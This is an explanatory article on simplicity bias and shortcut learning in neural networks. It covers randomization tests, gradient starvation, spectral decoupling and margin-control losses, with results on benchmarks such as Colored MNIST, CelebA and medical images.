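# Training methods that counteract simplicity bias and make neural networks learn diverse features

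## Why networks settle on the simplest feature, and how this is tested

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to rely on the simplest feature that predicts the labels in their training data and to ignore more complex features that also predict them. A feature is any property of the input that a model can use for its prediction, such as an object's colour or the background behind it. The networks learn by gradient descent, which measures the error on training examples and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce it. Ordinary training, which minimizes the average error over the whole training set, is called empirical risk minimization (ERM).

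A large literature links simplicity bias to networks doing well on new data, and *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) cites experiments in which a stronger preference for simple functions improved accuracy on image tasks. The bias becomes a problem when the simple feature stops predicting the label. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects examples. Networks that recognize cows on pasture fail on cows at the beach, because grass predicted "cow" in training. A pneumonia detector did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new hospitals because it had learned to tell hospitals apart, partly from a metal token on the scan, and to guess from each hospital's pneumonia rate.

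### One picture with two features

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built an artificial dataset by stacking a handwritten digit from MNIST and a small photograph of a vehicle from CIFAR-10 into each picture. One class pairs a 0 with a car, and the other pairs a 1 with a truck. In all 50,000 training images, either the digit or the vehicle alone is enough to identify the class.

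Suppose the goal is a vehicle classifier, and that later pictures pair cars with 1s. The vehicle is then the core feature, which still predicts the label after this change in the data (the "distribution shift"). The digit is a shortcut, or spurious feature, which predicts the label only in training. If the goal were a digit reader, the digit would be the core feature and the vehicle the shortcut. The training set would be the same for either goal, so it can't determine which feature is core. Accuracy on the changed data is called out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy.

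The logit is the network's raw output score, before a final step turns it into a probability. With two classes, truck and car, a positive logit means "truck" and a negative one means "car". The margin is the logit multiplied by the sign of the correct label (+1 for truck, −1 for car). It is positive when the prediction is right, and it grows as the network becomes more confident in the correct class. Shah and colleagues instead use "margin" to mean the distance from an example to the decision boundary, the surface in input space where the prediction flips.

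A model that reads the digit and one that recognizes the vehicle would fit these pictures about equally well. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified when it could return many predictors that perform equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They distinguish this from cases where the shortcut carries information that the core feature lacks, such as a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. Those marks could reflect knowledge that is not in the image, so a model that ignored them would score worse on the training distribution. In an underspecified problem, a model can ignore the shortcut and still score as well on that distribution.

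Underspecification alone would leave the choice among predictors to chance, but simplicity bias makes that choice predictable, at least when one feature is clearly simpler than the others.

### Counting linear pieces

The claim that networks settle on the simplest feature is circular if "simple" is defined by what networks learn. Shah and colleagues instead measure a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to reach the best possible accuracy from that feature alone. A feature that needs fewer pieces is simpler.

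Shah and colleagues built datasets from a known number of coordinates. In a "linear" coordinate, one class lies between 0.1 and 1 and the other between −1 and −0.1, so one cut separates them. In a "k-slab" coordinate, the classes alternate across k separate regions, so separating them takes k−1 cuts (four for five slabs, six for seven). A typical dataset has 50 coordinates, one linear and 49 slabs, and each coordinate alone predicts the label perfectly. They then rotated the data at random so that no single input to the network held a whole feature.

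In synthetic data, a feature's simplicity can be measured by counting the linear pieces in the decision boundary it requires, but nobody can make that count for a photograph of a truck. The claim that digits are simpler than vehicles therefore rests on an analogy with the synthetic data, though a very plausible one. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* proposes a measure based on frequencies instead, on the grounds that earlier measures depend on carefully controlled datasets.

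### The randomization test

Shah and colleagues test which feature a trained network uses by keeping its weights fixed and altering the test data. In the stacked pictures, they replace each digit with one drawn at random from all classes and leave the vehicle and label in place, so the digit no longer carries information about the label. If accuracy falls to 50%, the network depended entirely on the digit. If accuracy does not change, they randomize the vehicles instead. They also compare the logits before and after randomization and compute the AUC, which measures how well the logits rank one class above the other (1.0 is perfect, 0.5 is chance).

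On the synthetic data, randomizing the one simple coordinate reduced the AUC to 0.5 for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks. Randomizing all the complex coordinates left it at 1.0. Even the distribution of logits stayed the same, so the networks were no less confident when 49 complex features contradicted the simple one. With 249 complex features and a single simple one, a network 2,000 units wide still relied only on the simple one. The networks were able to learn the complex features, since they reached 100% accuracy when trained on the same number of examples with the simple coordinate removed.

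Four standard image networks (MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet, ResNet50 and DenseNet121) behaved the same way on the stacked pictures. Across three choices of digit and vehicle pairs, randomizing the digit lowered their AUC to between 0.50 and 0.54, while randomizing the vehicle left it at 1.00.

Networks can rely on a simple feature even when more complex ones predict better. The digit experiment did not show this, because the digit was slightly the better feature, with GoogLeNet reaching only 95.4% on the vehicles alone. In a further experiment, Shah and colleagues made the linear coordinate noisy, so that it could give at most 95% accuracy, and kept 49 seven-slab coordinates that each allow 100%. They trained six sizes of network and picked the best of 180 hyperparameter settings for each. Test accuracy was between 94% and 95%, and it fell to chance when they randomized the noisy coordinate, so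 the networks had used only the less accurate feature. Shah and colleagues add that a failed search does not prove that no variant of gradient descent could succeed. They do have a proof for a narrower case, a network with one hidden layer and data with one linear coordinate, one three-slab coordinate and otherwise noise. In that case, training makes the weights on the linear coordinate larger than those on the slab coordinate by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of the number of input dimensions.

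These results date from 2020 and come from data built to show the effect, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that it holds more widely. Later work has found the same effect, at least on the same kind of data. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, trained a small four-layer network on the stacked pictures and used a harsher version of the test, replacing each digit with one of the opposite class. The error rose to nearly 100%, compared with the 50% that random replacement would give. Replacing the vehicles had no effect. Muon, a newer optimizer meant to make better use of weaker directions in the weights, did not get the network to use the vehicle either. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes work from the same year on Transformers, the architecture behind current language models. The bias in these models was so strong that researchers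 could construct datasets from which they failed to learn when the data contained noise.

A network's accuracy can stay the same when one feature is shuffled, even if the network uses that feature. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) reports an experiment with eight redundant shortcuts in the same images, including a corner patch, a colour tint and a border. Randomizing one shortcut rarely flipped a prediction, because the other seven still supported the original prediction. A search based on flipped predictions found no shortcuts in three of five runs, while a search based on changes in the margin found all eight. Shah and colleagues' results are fairly safe from this problem, since they randomized all the complex features together and also examined the logits.

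### Ensembles and adversarial training

Shah and colleagues found that the usual remedies did not remove simplicity bias. They tried other activation functions, other optimizers (Adam and RMSProp), dropout, weight decay and different scales of random initialization.

An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks trained separately from different random starting points. Different starting points lead networks to learn different features only when those features are equally simple. On data with only five-slab coordinates, different networks learned different coordinates, and ensembles of five and ten networks improved test accuracy by about 15% and 20%. When the data included one simple but noisy coordinate, every network learned that coordinate and made mistakes on the same examples, so ensembles of three, five and ten networks all had the same 75% accuracy as a single network.

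Adversarial training adds to each training example the small perturbation that hurts the network most. On the stacked pictures, it raised accuracy under attack from about zero to between 98% and 99%, but the networks still ignored the vehicle, even though using more features might be expected to make them harder to fool. On synthetic data with ten five-slab and ten seven-slab coordinates, the networks became robust by combining several of the simpler five-slab features. When the perturbations were too large for those features to be enough, accuracy fell to 50%.

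Only initializing networks with weights already tuned to the complex features helped somewhat. These networks kept some of their reliance on those features but also came to rely on the simple one.

### Why learning stops

The usual loss for two classes is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin. The size of its slope, 1/(1 + e^m), determines how strongly an example affects the weights. It is 0.5 at a margin of zero, about 0.007 at a margin of 5, and less than 0.00005 at 10. The network learns the digit quickly, which soon gives every stacked picture a large margin. Each picture then has a hundredth of its original effect or less on all the weights, including those that might have come to detect trucks. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) formally analyzes this effect, which already had that name, and demonstrates it in a toy problem with points in a plane. When no straight line separates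 the two classes, the network learns a curved boundary that uses both axes. When the points are shifted slightly so that a straight line can separate them, the network uses only one axis, however long training continues.

More data helps in some cases. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) models a network as a compressor that minimizes the complexity of its rule plus the rule's total error over the training examples. This favours the simple rule when there are few examples and the more accurate rule when there are enough of them. Experiments on a variant of coloured digits followed this pattern. The switch comes when the number of examples reaches the difference in complexity divided by the difference in error per example. If the shortcut makes no errors in training, the second difference is zero or negative, so no amount of data of the same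 kind will cause the switch.

### The datasets that recur

Much therefore depends on whether the shortcut ever fails in training. The correlation is complete when the shortcut agrees with the label on every training example, and incomplete otherwise. Five image datasets recur in work on these methods.

| Dataset | What the label describes | Shortcut | Correlation in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Digit below 5, or 5 and above | Red or green ink | Incomplete: colour matches the label in 80% and 90% of images in two training sets, and in 10% at test |
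| MNIST-CIFAR | Car or truck (the stacked pictures) | Digit 0 or 1 | Complete |
| Waterbirds | Land bird or waterbird | Land or water in the background | Incomplete: 240 exceptions in 4,795 images |
| CelebA hair colour | Blond or not | Gender | Incomplete: 1,387 blond men in 162,770 images |
| Biased Activity Recognition | One of six activities, such as climbing | The place, such as a rock wall | Complete |

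Arjovsky and colleagues (2019) introduced Colored MNIST in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, and *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) describes how to build it. A quarter of the labels are flipped at random, so a perfect digit reader scores 75% and a model that looks only at colour does better in training. As in the ink-mark case, dropping the shortcut lowers training accuracy.

On Waterbirds and CelebA, researchers usually report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists the subgroup counts for both datasets. In Waterbirds, the worst subgroup is often waterbirds on land, which has 56 training images. The gender shortcut in CelebA works mainly for men, only 2% of whom are blond. Being female is a poor predictor of blond hair because three quarters of the women are not blond.

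### Learning more features and choosing the right one

Some training methods help a network, or a set of networks, learn features beyond the simplest, while others decide which of the learned features the final prediction should use. When the correlation is complete, that decision requires information beyond the labelled training data. A method that only adds features may therefore learn a second shortcut. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa et al., 2019) takes a different approach, reweighting known groups so that training focuses on those with the highest loss. This requires group labels and some examples on which the shortcut fails, and the stacked pictures contain no such examples.

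## Spectral decoupling: penalising large outputs

Once the digit has given a stacked picture a large margin, the network almost stops learning from that picture. One way to keep it learning is to penalize large margins, most simply by adding the square of each logit to the loss. Pezeshki and colleagues proposed this in *Gradient Starvation* and named it spectral decoupling. It takes one extra line of code, and the training step needs no group labels, second network or knowledge of the shortcut. They derived the penalty from a theory of how features compete during training, which also helps predict where the penalty will fail.

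### Features as directions

The theory covers a simplified case, an extremely wide network whose weights barely move during training. The network's logits are then almost a linear function of its weights (the "neural tangent kernel" regime). A table with one row per training example and one column per weight describes how the logits depend on the weights. Each entry is the change in that example's logit per unit change in that weight. Pezeshki and colleagues multiply each row by the sign of the correct label, so that the table describes margins.

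They then apply singular value decomposition, which splits a table of numbers into independent directions, and count each direction as one feature. For feature j, the decomposition gives a combination of weights v_j, a strength s_j, and a number u_ij that measures how much of the feature example i contains. The network's response to the feature is z_j = s_j (v_j · θ), where θ is the change in the weights since the start of training. The margin of example i is the sum of u_ij z_j over all features. If u_ij is positive for every example, feature j always agrees with the label.

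A feature in this sense may not match a property that a person would name, such as colour or shape. If two properties always occur together in fixed proportion in the training data, they share a single direction and count as one feature.

### How a strong feature starves a weak one

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and others coined the term "gradient starvation" in 2018. Under a later, exact definition, feature i starves feature j if increasing i's strength, s_i, lowers z_j*, the network's response to j at the training optimum. That is, dz_j*/d(s_i²) < 0.

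Pezeshki and colleagues start from the usual loss with weight decay, a penalty on the size of the weights:

Σ log(1 + e^(−m_i)) + (λ/2) ‖θ‖²

Here m_i is the margin of example i, and λ sets how strong the penalty is. Write α_i = 1/(1 + e^(m_i)) for the size of the loss's slope at example i, the quantity that shrinks as the network grows confident. At the optimum, the pull of the examples on the weights balances the pull of weight decay towards zero. If φ_k is the row of the table for example k, this balance gives θ = (1/λ) Σ α_k φ_k, and the margins follow:

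m_i = (1/λ) Σ_k K_ik α_k, with K_ik = φ_i · φ_k = Σ_j u_ij s_j² u_kj

K_ik measures how much examples i and k overlap, weighting each feature by the square of its strength. The margin of one example therefore depends on the slopes of all the others that share features with it. Spectral decoupling is meant to remove this coupling.

Pezeshki and colleagues derive the same equation differently. They rewrite the minimization over weights as a maximization over the α's and treat the α's as a system that changes over time until it settles. The original and rewritten problems have the same end point but can take different paths to it, so the theory describes where training ends but gives little information about the order in which a network learns things.

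Their main theorem concerns two features, the first stronger than the second, and two groups of examples that each contain mostly one feature plus a small amount δ of the other. Under these conditions, strengthening the first feature reduces the response to the second. Examples with mostly the second feature also contain a little of the first, so when the first gets stronger, their margins grow, their slopes shrink, and they contribute less to learning the second feature. In a numerical check with two data points, Pezeshki and colleagues held the strength of the second feature at 2 and raised that of the first from 2 to 6, and the response to the second fell as predicted.

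In the theory, features do not interact, and so cannot starve one another, if they all have the same strength or if each occurs in only one example. The proof assumes that δ is small and that weight decay is weak compared with the strengths of the features.

Pezeshki and colleagues point out that starvation can also protect a network from overfitting when the dominant feature keeps predicting the label, because the network never learns the weaker and noisier features.

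### Replacing weight decay with a penalty on the logits

Spectral decoupling drops weight decay and penalizes the squared logits instead. A squared logit equals a squared margin, because the sign disappears, so the loss becomes:

Σ log(1 + e^(−m_i)) + (λ/2) Σ m_i²

The condition at the optimum is now Σ (α_i − λ m_i) φ_i = 0. If the network is flexible enough to set each example's margin separately, every bracket must be zero, so α_i = λ m_i. This equation no longer contains the overlaps K_ik, and so no longer depends on the strengths of the features. Each example's margin therefore depends only on λ, and strengthening the first feature no longer lowers the response to the second.

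The same cancellation appears in the penalty on each direction. Weight decay penalises a unit of weight equally in every direction, but that unit adds more margin in a strong direction, so strong features reach a given margin with a smaller penalty. The sum of squared logits equals Σ s_j² (v_j · θ)², which scales the penalty on each direction by the square of its strength and so removes the strong feature's advantage.

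Pezeshki and colleagues also give a more intuitive account. A network can reduce its loss on a difficult example by becoming more confident in a feature it already uses or by learning a new one. The first option also increases the logits of examples the network already classifies confidently, which the penalty discourages.

These results hold for a linearized network with two classes, and the theorem on starvation also assumes two features. Pezeshki and colleagues sketch an extension to more classes. A larger limitation is that a linearized network only reweights the features it had at initialization, while ordinary networks form new features as they train. Pezeshki and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on experiments with ordinary networks to address it.

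### A two-weight example

A model with two weights shows what the penalty can do and where it stops working. The numbers below are illustrative and do not come from any of the papers. They are calculated from the two loss formulas, with the loss averaged over examples and λ = 0.1.

Each example has a strong shortcut signal and a weak core signal, both measured relative to the correct label. The core signal is always 1. The shortcut signal is 3 in 90% of examples and −3 in the other 10%, where it points to the wrong label. The model's margin is a weighted sum of the two signals.

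| Training data | Penalty | Shortcut weight | Core weight | Margin on (3, 1) | Margin on (−3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (3, 1), 10% (−3, 1) | Weight decay | 0.44 | 1.20 | 2.51 | −0.11 |
| 90% (3, 1), 10% (−3, 1) | Squared logits | 0 | 1.63 | 1.63 | 1.63 |
| All (3, 1) | Weight decay | 1.01 | 0.34 | 3.36 | −2.69 |
| All (3, 1) | Squared logits | 0.49 | 0.16 | 1.63 | −1.31 |

A model trained with weight decay misclassifies the minority examples. With the logit penalty, the training objective is lowest when every example has a margin of 1.63, the point where the slope of the loss equals the slope of the penalty. The model therefore learns to ignore the shortcut, because only then can it give both majority and minority examples that margin.

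*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) simulates the same kind of two-signal problem. In its simulations, a linear model's behaviour on the minority depended on whether the shortcut's strength times (2α − 1) exceeded the core feature's strength, where α is the share of examples on which the shortcut is right. In the example above, that product is 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 and the core feature's strength is 1, which is well inside the region where the model relies on the shortcut.

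The comparison is somewhat unfair to weight decay, because 0.1 is a strong setting for this model. At 0.01, the model classifies the minority correctly with a margin of about 1.81, although the shortcut keeps some weight. Weight decay can even help in real networks. *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* (2026) describes a test on CIFAR-10 photographs with a planted shortcut that was right 95% of the time. Networks with very weak weight decay kept relying on the shortcut, those with very strong weight decay learned little, and those with intermediate weight decay did best on clean images, at about 58% accuracy.

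The lower half of the table covers training data in which every example carries (3, 1). When the two weights start at zero, each training step changes them in a ratio of 3 to 1 under either penalty. The shortcut then contributes nine times as much to the margin as the core feature, because its weight and its signal are both three times as large. The logit penalty shrinks both contributions (to 1.47 and 0.16) without changing their ratio. When the shortcut later points the wrong way, both models fail, though the one with the logit penalty is less confident in its mistakes. In the theory's terms, the data contain only one feature, the direction (3, 1), so there is no second feature for gradient starvation to suppress.

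*Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* reports a parallel result for weight decay on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy was 78.2% when the shortcut was right half the time and 74.8% when it was right 80% of the time. When the shortcut was always right, clean accuracy fell to 10.2%, which is chance for ten classes. This pattern is consistent with spectral decoupling's later failure on collages of four images, where every image predicts the label.

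Pezeshki and colleagues are more hopeful about such data. They discuss a thought experiment, borrowed from earlier work, about a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every game. A network can learn chess or just follow the arrows. They think learning the arrows is a problem only because the network then has no incentive to learn chess, although the information is in the book. But if every game has an equally clear arrow, a penalty on logits does not create that incentive, at least in the two-weight model. A network that did learn both would still have to rely on its knowledge of chess more than on a misleading arrow.

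When signal strength varies between examples, the penalty favours the feature whose strength stays the same, which can be either the core feature or the shortcut. If half the examples have shortcut and core signals of (3, 1) and half have (2, 1), the penalty drives the shortcut's weight to zero, even though the shortcut is always right. If half have (3, 1) and half have (3, 2), the penalty removes the core feature instead, whereas weight decay would leave it some weight. The second case may be closer to practice, since a simple feature such as a patch of colour tends to look much the same in every picture, while digits or vehicles vary.

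Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi (2026) prove a general form of this for linear classifiers in *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization*. Without a penalty, training pushes margins towards infinity. With a squared-logit or similar convex penalty, each example has a finite target, and training clusters the margins around it as tightly as possible. For normally distributed data, this selects the weights that give the margins the smallest spread relative to their average. In the first two-weight example, the shortcut has a spread of 1.8 and an average of 2.4, while the core signal has no spread. Label smoothing, a common technique that trains a network towards slightly less than full certainty, belongs to the same family of penalties, so many networks are already trained with a similar penalty.

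Beck and colleagues tested the theory on image features from a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. They trained only a linear classifier on these fixed features to tell planes from cats. Accuracy jumped as soon as they added the penalty, then changed little as they made it stronger. They also enlarged the parts of the features unrelated to the difference between the classes. This badly hurt the ordinary classifier but hurt the penalized one much less, which fits the claim of Pezeshki and colleagues that the strength of a direction should stop mattering with the penalty.

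In theory, if one feature carries no noise, the penalized classifier finds it exactly, but only when there are fewer input dimensions than training examples. This restriction matters for large networks. With more dimensions than examples, many different weight settings give every example its target output, and training reaches one that includes irrelevant directions. Beck and colleagues leave open what happens when a network learns its features and classifier together, which is how people normally use spectral decoupling.

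### Coloured digits, faces and perturbed photographs

Pezeshki and colleagues tested the penalty on ordinary networks. In their toy problem with points in a plane, the network did not learn to use both axes with weight decay, dropout, batch normalization or the Adam optimizer. With spectral decoupling, it learned a curved boundary that used both axes and lay further from the data points. The horizontal axis alone was enough to separate the classes in the training data, so the penalty can help even when a shortcut works on every training example, provided that some examples lie much closer to the boundary than others.

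On Colored MNIST, a small two-layer network trained in the ordinary way on the two pooled training sets reached 23.7% accuracy on the test set, where colour points to the wrong label 90% of the time. Spectral decoupling reached 68.4%, and a network trained on grey digits, with no colour to rely on, reached 73.0%. Invariant risk minimization and risk extrapolation, which use the difference between the training sets, reached 67.1% and 68.7%. Spectral decoupling did about as well without using information about which set each example came from.

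Pezeshki and colleagues chose the settings for every method in the comparison by test accuracy, as is usual on this benchmark. For spectral decoupling, these settings included when to switch the penalty on, and they chose step 450 of 2,000. They note that ordinary overfitting begins at about the same step, so it might be possible to choose the step without test data, but they did not show this. They present the result only as evidence that the penalty gives some control over which features a network learns. The ordinary network in this experiment also used no weight decay, so the comparison does not test the theory's contrast between weight decay and spectral decoupling.

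They then tested the networks on blank images that showed only the colour, again mostly the wrong one. The network with ordinary training and the one with spectral decoupling both scored 9.4%, so both had learned to go by colour. The network trained with invariant risk minimization scored 49.6%, about what guessing would give, so it did ignore colour. The network with spectral decoupling was less confident than the one with ordinary training: the entropy of its predictions, which is zero when a network is completely certain, was 0.41 rather than 0.00. When the images also contained a digit, the network with spectral decoupling was unsure enough about the colour for the digit to outweigh it.

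On Colored MNIST, spectral decoupling therefore made the network learn an additional feature and rely less on colour, without removing the colour shortcut. This was enough here, where the colour is wrong in 10% to 20% of the training images, but a network that still responds to colour could misclassify images in which the digit is hard to read.

The CelebA result looks the most impressive. A ResNet-50 with ordinary training had 40.35% accuracy on the worst group, blond men. Spectral decoupling raised this to 83.24%, while average accuracy fell from 94.61% to 91.64%. On the same group, Learning from Failure, which trains two networks at once, reached 81.24%, and Group DRO, the reweighting method of Sagawa and colleagues, reached 87.78%.

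For this experiment Pezeshki and colleagues changed the penalty to (λ/2)(ŷ − γ)², where ŷ is the logit, so that it pulls logits towards a target γ instead of zero. They tuned λ and γ separately for each class (λ = 0.088 and γ = 0.44 for one, λ = 0.012 and γ = 2.5 for the other) and chose the values with the best worst-group accuracy. Computing that accuracy requires knowing which people in the pictures are men, so tuning used group labels even though training did not.

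The separate settings may also improve results without teaching the network new features. Pezeshki and colleagues say they treated the classes differently because one had 5.65 times as many examples as the other. Blond men are the smallest group and belong to the smaller class, so anything that makes the network more likely to answer "blond" will help them, whatever features it uses. There was no test on CelebA like the colour-only test to separate these explanations.

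In the third set of experiments, a four-layer convolutional network classified CIFAR photographs, with and without small perturbations that an attack algorithm had found to cause errors. On CIFAR-10 (ten classes), the penalty raised accuracy on perturbed images from 30.1% to 67.7% and barely changed accuracy on clean images (92.8% and 92.9%). On CIFAR-100 (100 classes), it raised perturbed accuracy from 14.3% to 24.9% and clean accuracy from 69.2% to 70.5%. The researchers chose the penalty's strength by the average of clean and perturbed accuracy, and stronger settings lowered clean accuracy. These are large gains against one type of attack, but they are weaker evidence about shortcuts, because a network can become harder to fool without using more features, as adversarial training on the stacked pictures showed.

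### Medical images

The most detailed outside test of spectral decoupling is *Spectral decoupling for training transferable neural networks in medical imaging* (Pohjonen, Stürenberg and colleagues, 2021). The researchers trained networks to find prostate cancer in microscope slides and COVID-19 in chest X-rays, and compared spectral decoupling with ordinary weight decay. They repeated each experiment five times and switched weight decay off whenever they used spectral decoupling.

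They began with an artificial shortcut. In a training set of 200,000 slide images, they cut 16 small squares out of 25% of the healthy samples and 2.5% of the cancerous ones, so that holes were associated with healthy tissue. In the test set, every cancerous sample had the holes and no healthy one did. Networks trained with weight decay reached 75.2% accuracy and detected 52.3% of the cancers. Those trained with spectral decoupling reached 83.7% and detected 71.5%. Networks trained with holes in every image, which made the holes uninformative, reached 87.5% and detected 83.2%.

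The simple squared-logit penalty did not help in this test. Only the variant with four settings improved accuracy, and those settings were chosen through a long search that used the test set. Small changes to them made accuracy drop noticeably. Maps of the image regions that influenced the predictions looked much the same for both methods. Pohjonen and colleagues conclude that the result shows only a degree of control over features, much as Pezeshki and colleagues had concluded about the coloured digits.

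For the remaining prostate experiments they used the simple penalty, with a single setting (λ = 0.01) chosen on validation data from the training hospital. This is a fairer test. They trained the networks on slides from Helsinki University Hospital and evaluated them on four sets of images, each further from the training data than the one before. Spectral decoupling improved accuracy on these sets by 0.35, 1.0, 3.6 and 9.5 percentage points, in that order. The largest gain was on slides from Radboud University Medical Center, which had used a different scanner.

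Part of that gain seems to come from differences in the dyes used to stain tissue. When Pohjonen and colleagues digitally matched the stains of the Radboud slides to those of the training data, the weight-decay networks gained 7.5 points, though they still did worse than the networks with spectral decoupling. Spectral decoupling also beat weight decay by 12.4 points on images that were heavily blurred, a change the networks had not seen in training, and by 4.6 points on images that were heavily sharpened, a change the training images included. Artificially weakening the dye that marks cell nuclei hurt both methods about equally.

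The chest X-rays contained a natural shortcut. One training set had COVID-19 patients and uninfected patients from the same group of hospitals. A second added more than 100,000 X-rays of uninfected patients from a single hospital in Valencia, so a network could do well by recognizing that hospital. Pohjonen and colleagues trained networks with spectral decoupling or weight decay and measured their AUC on a separate international collection. One method scored 0.812 and the other 0.778 after training on the first set, and the scores were 0.747 and 0.711 after training on the second. They state repeatedly that spectral decoupling did better in both cases, but in the sentence that lists the scores they attribute the higher ones to weight decay, so it is uncertain which method did better.

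More importantly, both methods got worse, by 0.065 and 0.067, when trained on more than ten times as much data, so the penalty did nothing to stop the networks from exploiting the new shortcut. Pohjonen and colleagues attribute this to how easy the hospital was to recognize. They credit the better scores they report for spectral decoupling to a general resistance to changes in the images, and advise removing obvious shortcuts from the data before training.

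### Starvation beyond the penalty

Research from 2025 and 2026 seems to have used the idea of gradient starvation more than the penalty itself. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) uses it to explain why ResNet-50 networks depend on the coarse, slowly varying parts of images in datasets of tissue, textiles and ground surfaces. Once a network starts to learn from a few of these coarse components, the fine detail receives too little gradient for the network to learn it equally well. The pattern held across runs with different random starts.

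Ghanooni, Mustafa and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Features in Contrastive Learning with Spectral Regularization*, address a related problem in networks that learn from images without labels. They trace these networks' reliance on spurious features to a few directions in the internal representation that become dominant early in training. Their method pushes all directions towards equal strength. In the theory of Pezeshki and colleagues, equal strength is one of the two cases in which starvation cannot occur. Ghanooni and colleagues report that their method consistently improves robustness when added to SimCLR and SimSiam, two standard training methods.

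Work on language models uses the term more loosely. *Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) applies it to Transformers that learn grammatical patterns before meaning. It argues that the loss curves much more steeply along the weight directions for syntax, so those directions dominate each update and the model learns meaning slowly. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) uses starvation to explain why models spend most of their training on common words and phrases before they learn the rare words on which an answer depends. Both papers use the term for how quickly a model learns something, whereas the 2020 definition concerns what the network responds to after training. Under that definition, a feature that the model learns slowly is not starved if the model eventually learns it.

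## Equal margins and feature reconstruction: other changes to the loss

In the two-weight example, the squared-logit penalty removed the shortcut because only the core feature could give every example the same margin. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, use this property to build a family of losses, which they call margin control, that includes spectral decoupling. They explain ERM's reliance on shortcuts differently, attributing it to the kind of solution that gradient descent approaches when it can fit every training example.

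### A task with a perfect core feature

Puli and colleagues study tasks where the core feature alone determines the label. For example, a bird's appearance determines whether it is a waterbird, and the background adds no information. Shortcut learning is often explained by the shortcut carrying information that the core feature lacks, as the doctors' ink marks did, but that explanation does not apply to these tasks.

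Their simplest version has a label y that is +1 or −1 with equal probability and an input x = (B·z, y, δ). The first entry is the shortcut, where z equals y in 90% of training examples and −y in the rest, and B strengthens its signal. The second entry is the core feature, which equals the label. The remaining entries, δ, are random noise. With B = 10, 300 entries in x and 1,000 training examples, a linear model could fit the data perfectly using only the second entry.

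ERM did not find that solution. After 50,000 passes through the data, the model classified every training example correctly but got less than 40% right on test data where the shortcut was wrong 90% of the time. It had fitted the training examples that contradict the shortcut by memorizing their noise, which does not help on new examples. In a version with 800 inputs, very mild weight decay raised test accuracy to only about 50%, and stronger settings did worse than no weight decay. Weight decay favours strong signals, and the shortcut's signal is ten times as strong as the core feature's.

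### Why the largest margin favours the shortcut

When a straight boundary can separate the classes, gradient descent on the usual loss gradually turns the weights towards the max-margin solution, which is the set of weights with the smallest sum of squares that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. A solution that uses only the core feature needs a weight of 1 on it, so its sum of squares is 1.

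The shortcut allows a solution with smaller weights. A weight of about 1/B on it gives a margin of 1 wherever it is right and −1 on the k exceptions. To correct the exceptions, the model can set its noise weights to γ times the sum of the exceptions' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label. This adds about γd to the margin of each exception, where d is the number of inputs, because each exception's noise overlaps fully with itself. On other examples, the overlaps are random and change the margin by only about γ√(kd). If d is much larger than k, setting γ to about 2/d therefore corrects the exceptions and barely affects the other examples. The squared weights then add up to roughly 4k/d + 1/B². With 1,000 inputs per exception and B = 10, that is about 0.014, far below 1.

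Puli and colleagues prove that, when the exceptions are few and B and d are large enough, the shortcut contributes more to the max-margin model's output than the core feature does. The model then does worse than chance on new exceptions. The theorem also covers models with fewer weights than training examples, so the failure does not require excess weights. But it requires d to be at least some constant times k·log(3n), where n is the number of training examples. In the experiment above, k·log(3n) is about 800 and d is 300, so the theorem may not cover it.

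Equal margins rule out this solution. Any weight on the shortcut raises the margin where the shortcut is right and lowers it on the exceptions. The noise would have to cancel this difference exactly on every example, which is almost surely impossible with more examples than input dimensions. The only linear model with the same margin on every training example therefore puts all its weight on the core feature. The proof requires at least one exception, because a shortcut that is always right gives equal margins too. It also requires more examples than input dimensions, as does the theory of Beck and colleagues. Large networks usually don't meet this second condition, so Puli and colleagues use weight decay to choose among equal-margin solutions and rely on experiments to show that this works.

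### Four losses

The usual loss at margin m is ℓ(m) = log(1 + e^(−m)), and σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Each of the four losses falls as the margin grows to a threshold and then rises, so training pulls all margins towards the threshold.

| Name | Loss at margin m | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| σ-damp | ℓ(m·(1 − σ(m/T))) | Temperature T; lowest at m ≈ 1.28T |
| σ-stitch | ℓ(m) up to m = u, then ℓ(2u − m) | Threshold u; lowest at m = u |
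| marg-log | ℓ(m) + λ·log(1 + m²) | Strength λ |
| Spectral decoupling | ℓ(m) + λ·m² | Strength λ |

All four reached 100% or nearly 100% test accuracy on the linear task. They also reached 100% with a two-layer network, while ERM was still below 50% after 40,000 passes.

The theory behind spectral decoupling does not readily explain its success here. The theorem on gradient starvation assumes that different training examples barely overlap, but in this task, examples with the same label and shortcut value overlap strongly because the shortcut alone contributes 100 to their inner product. Puli and colleagues argue that the result comes from equal margins, not gradient starvation.

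### Photographs and online comments

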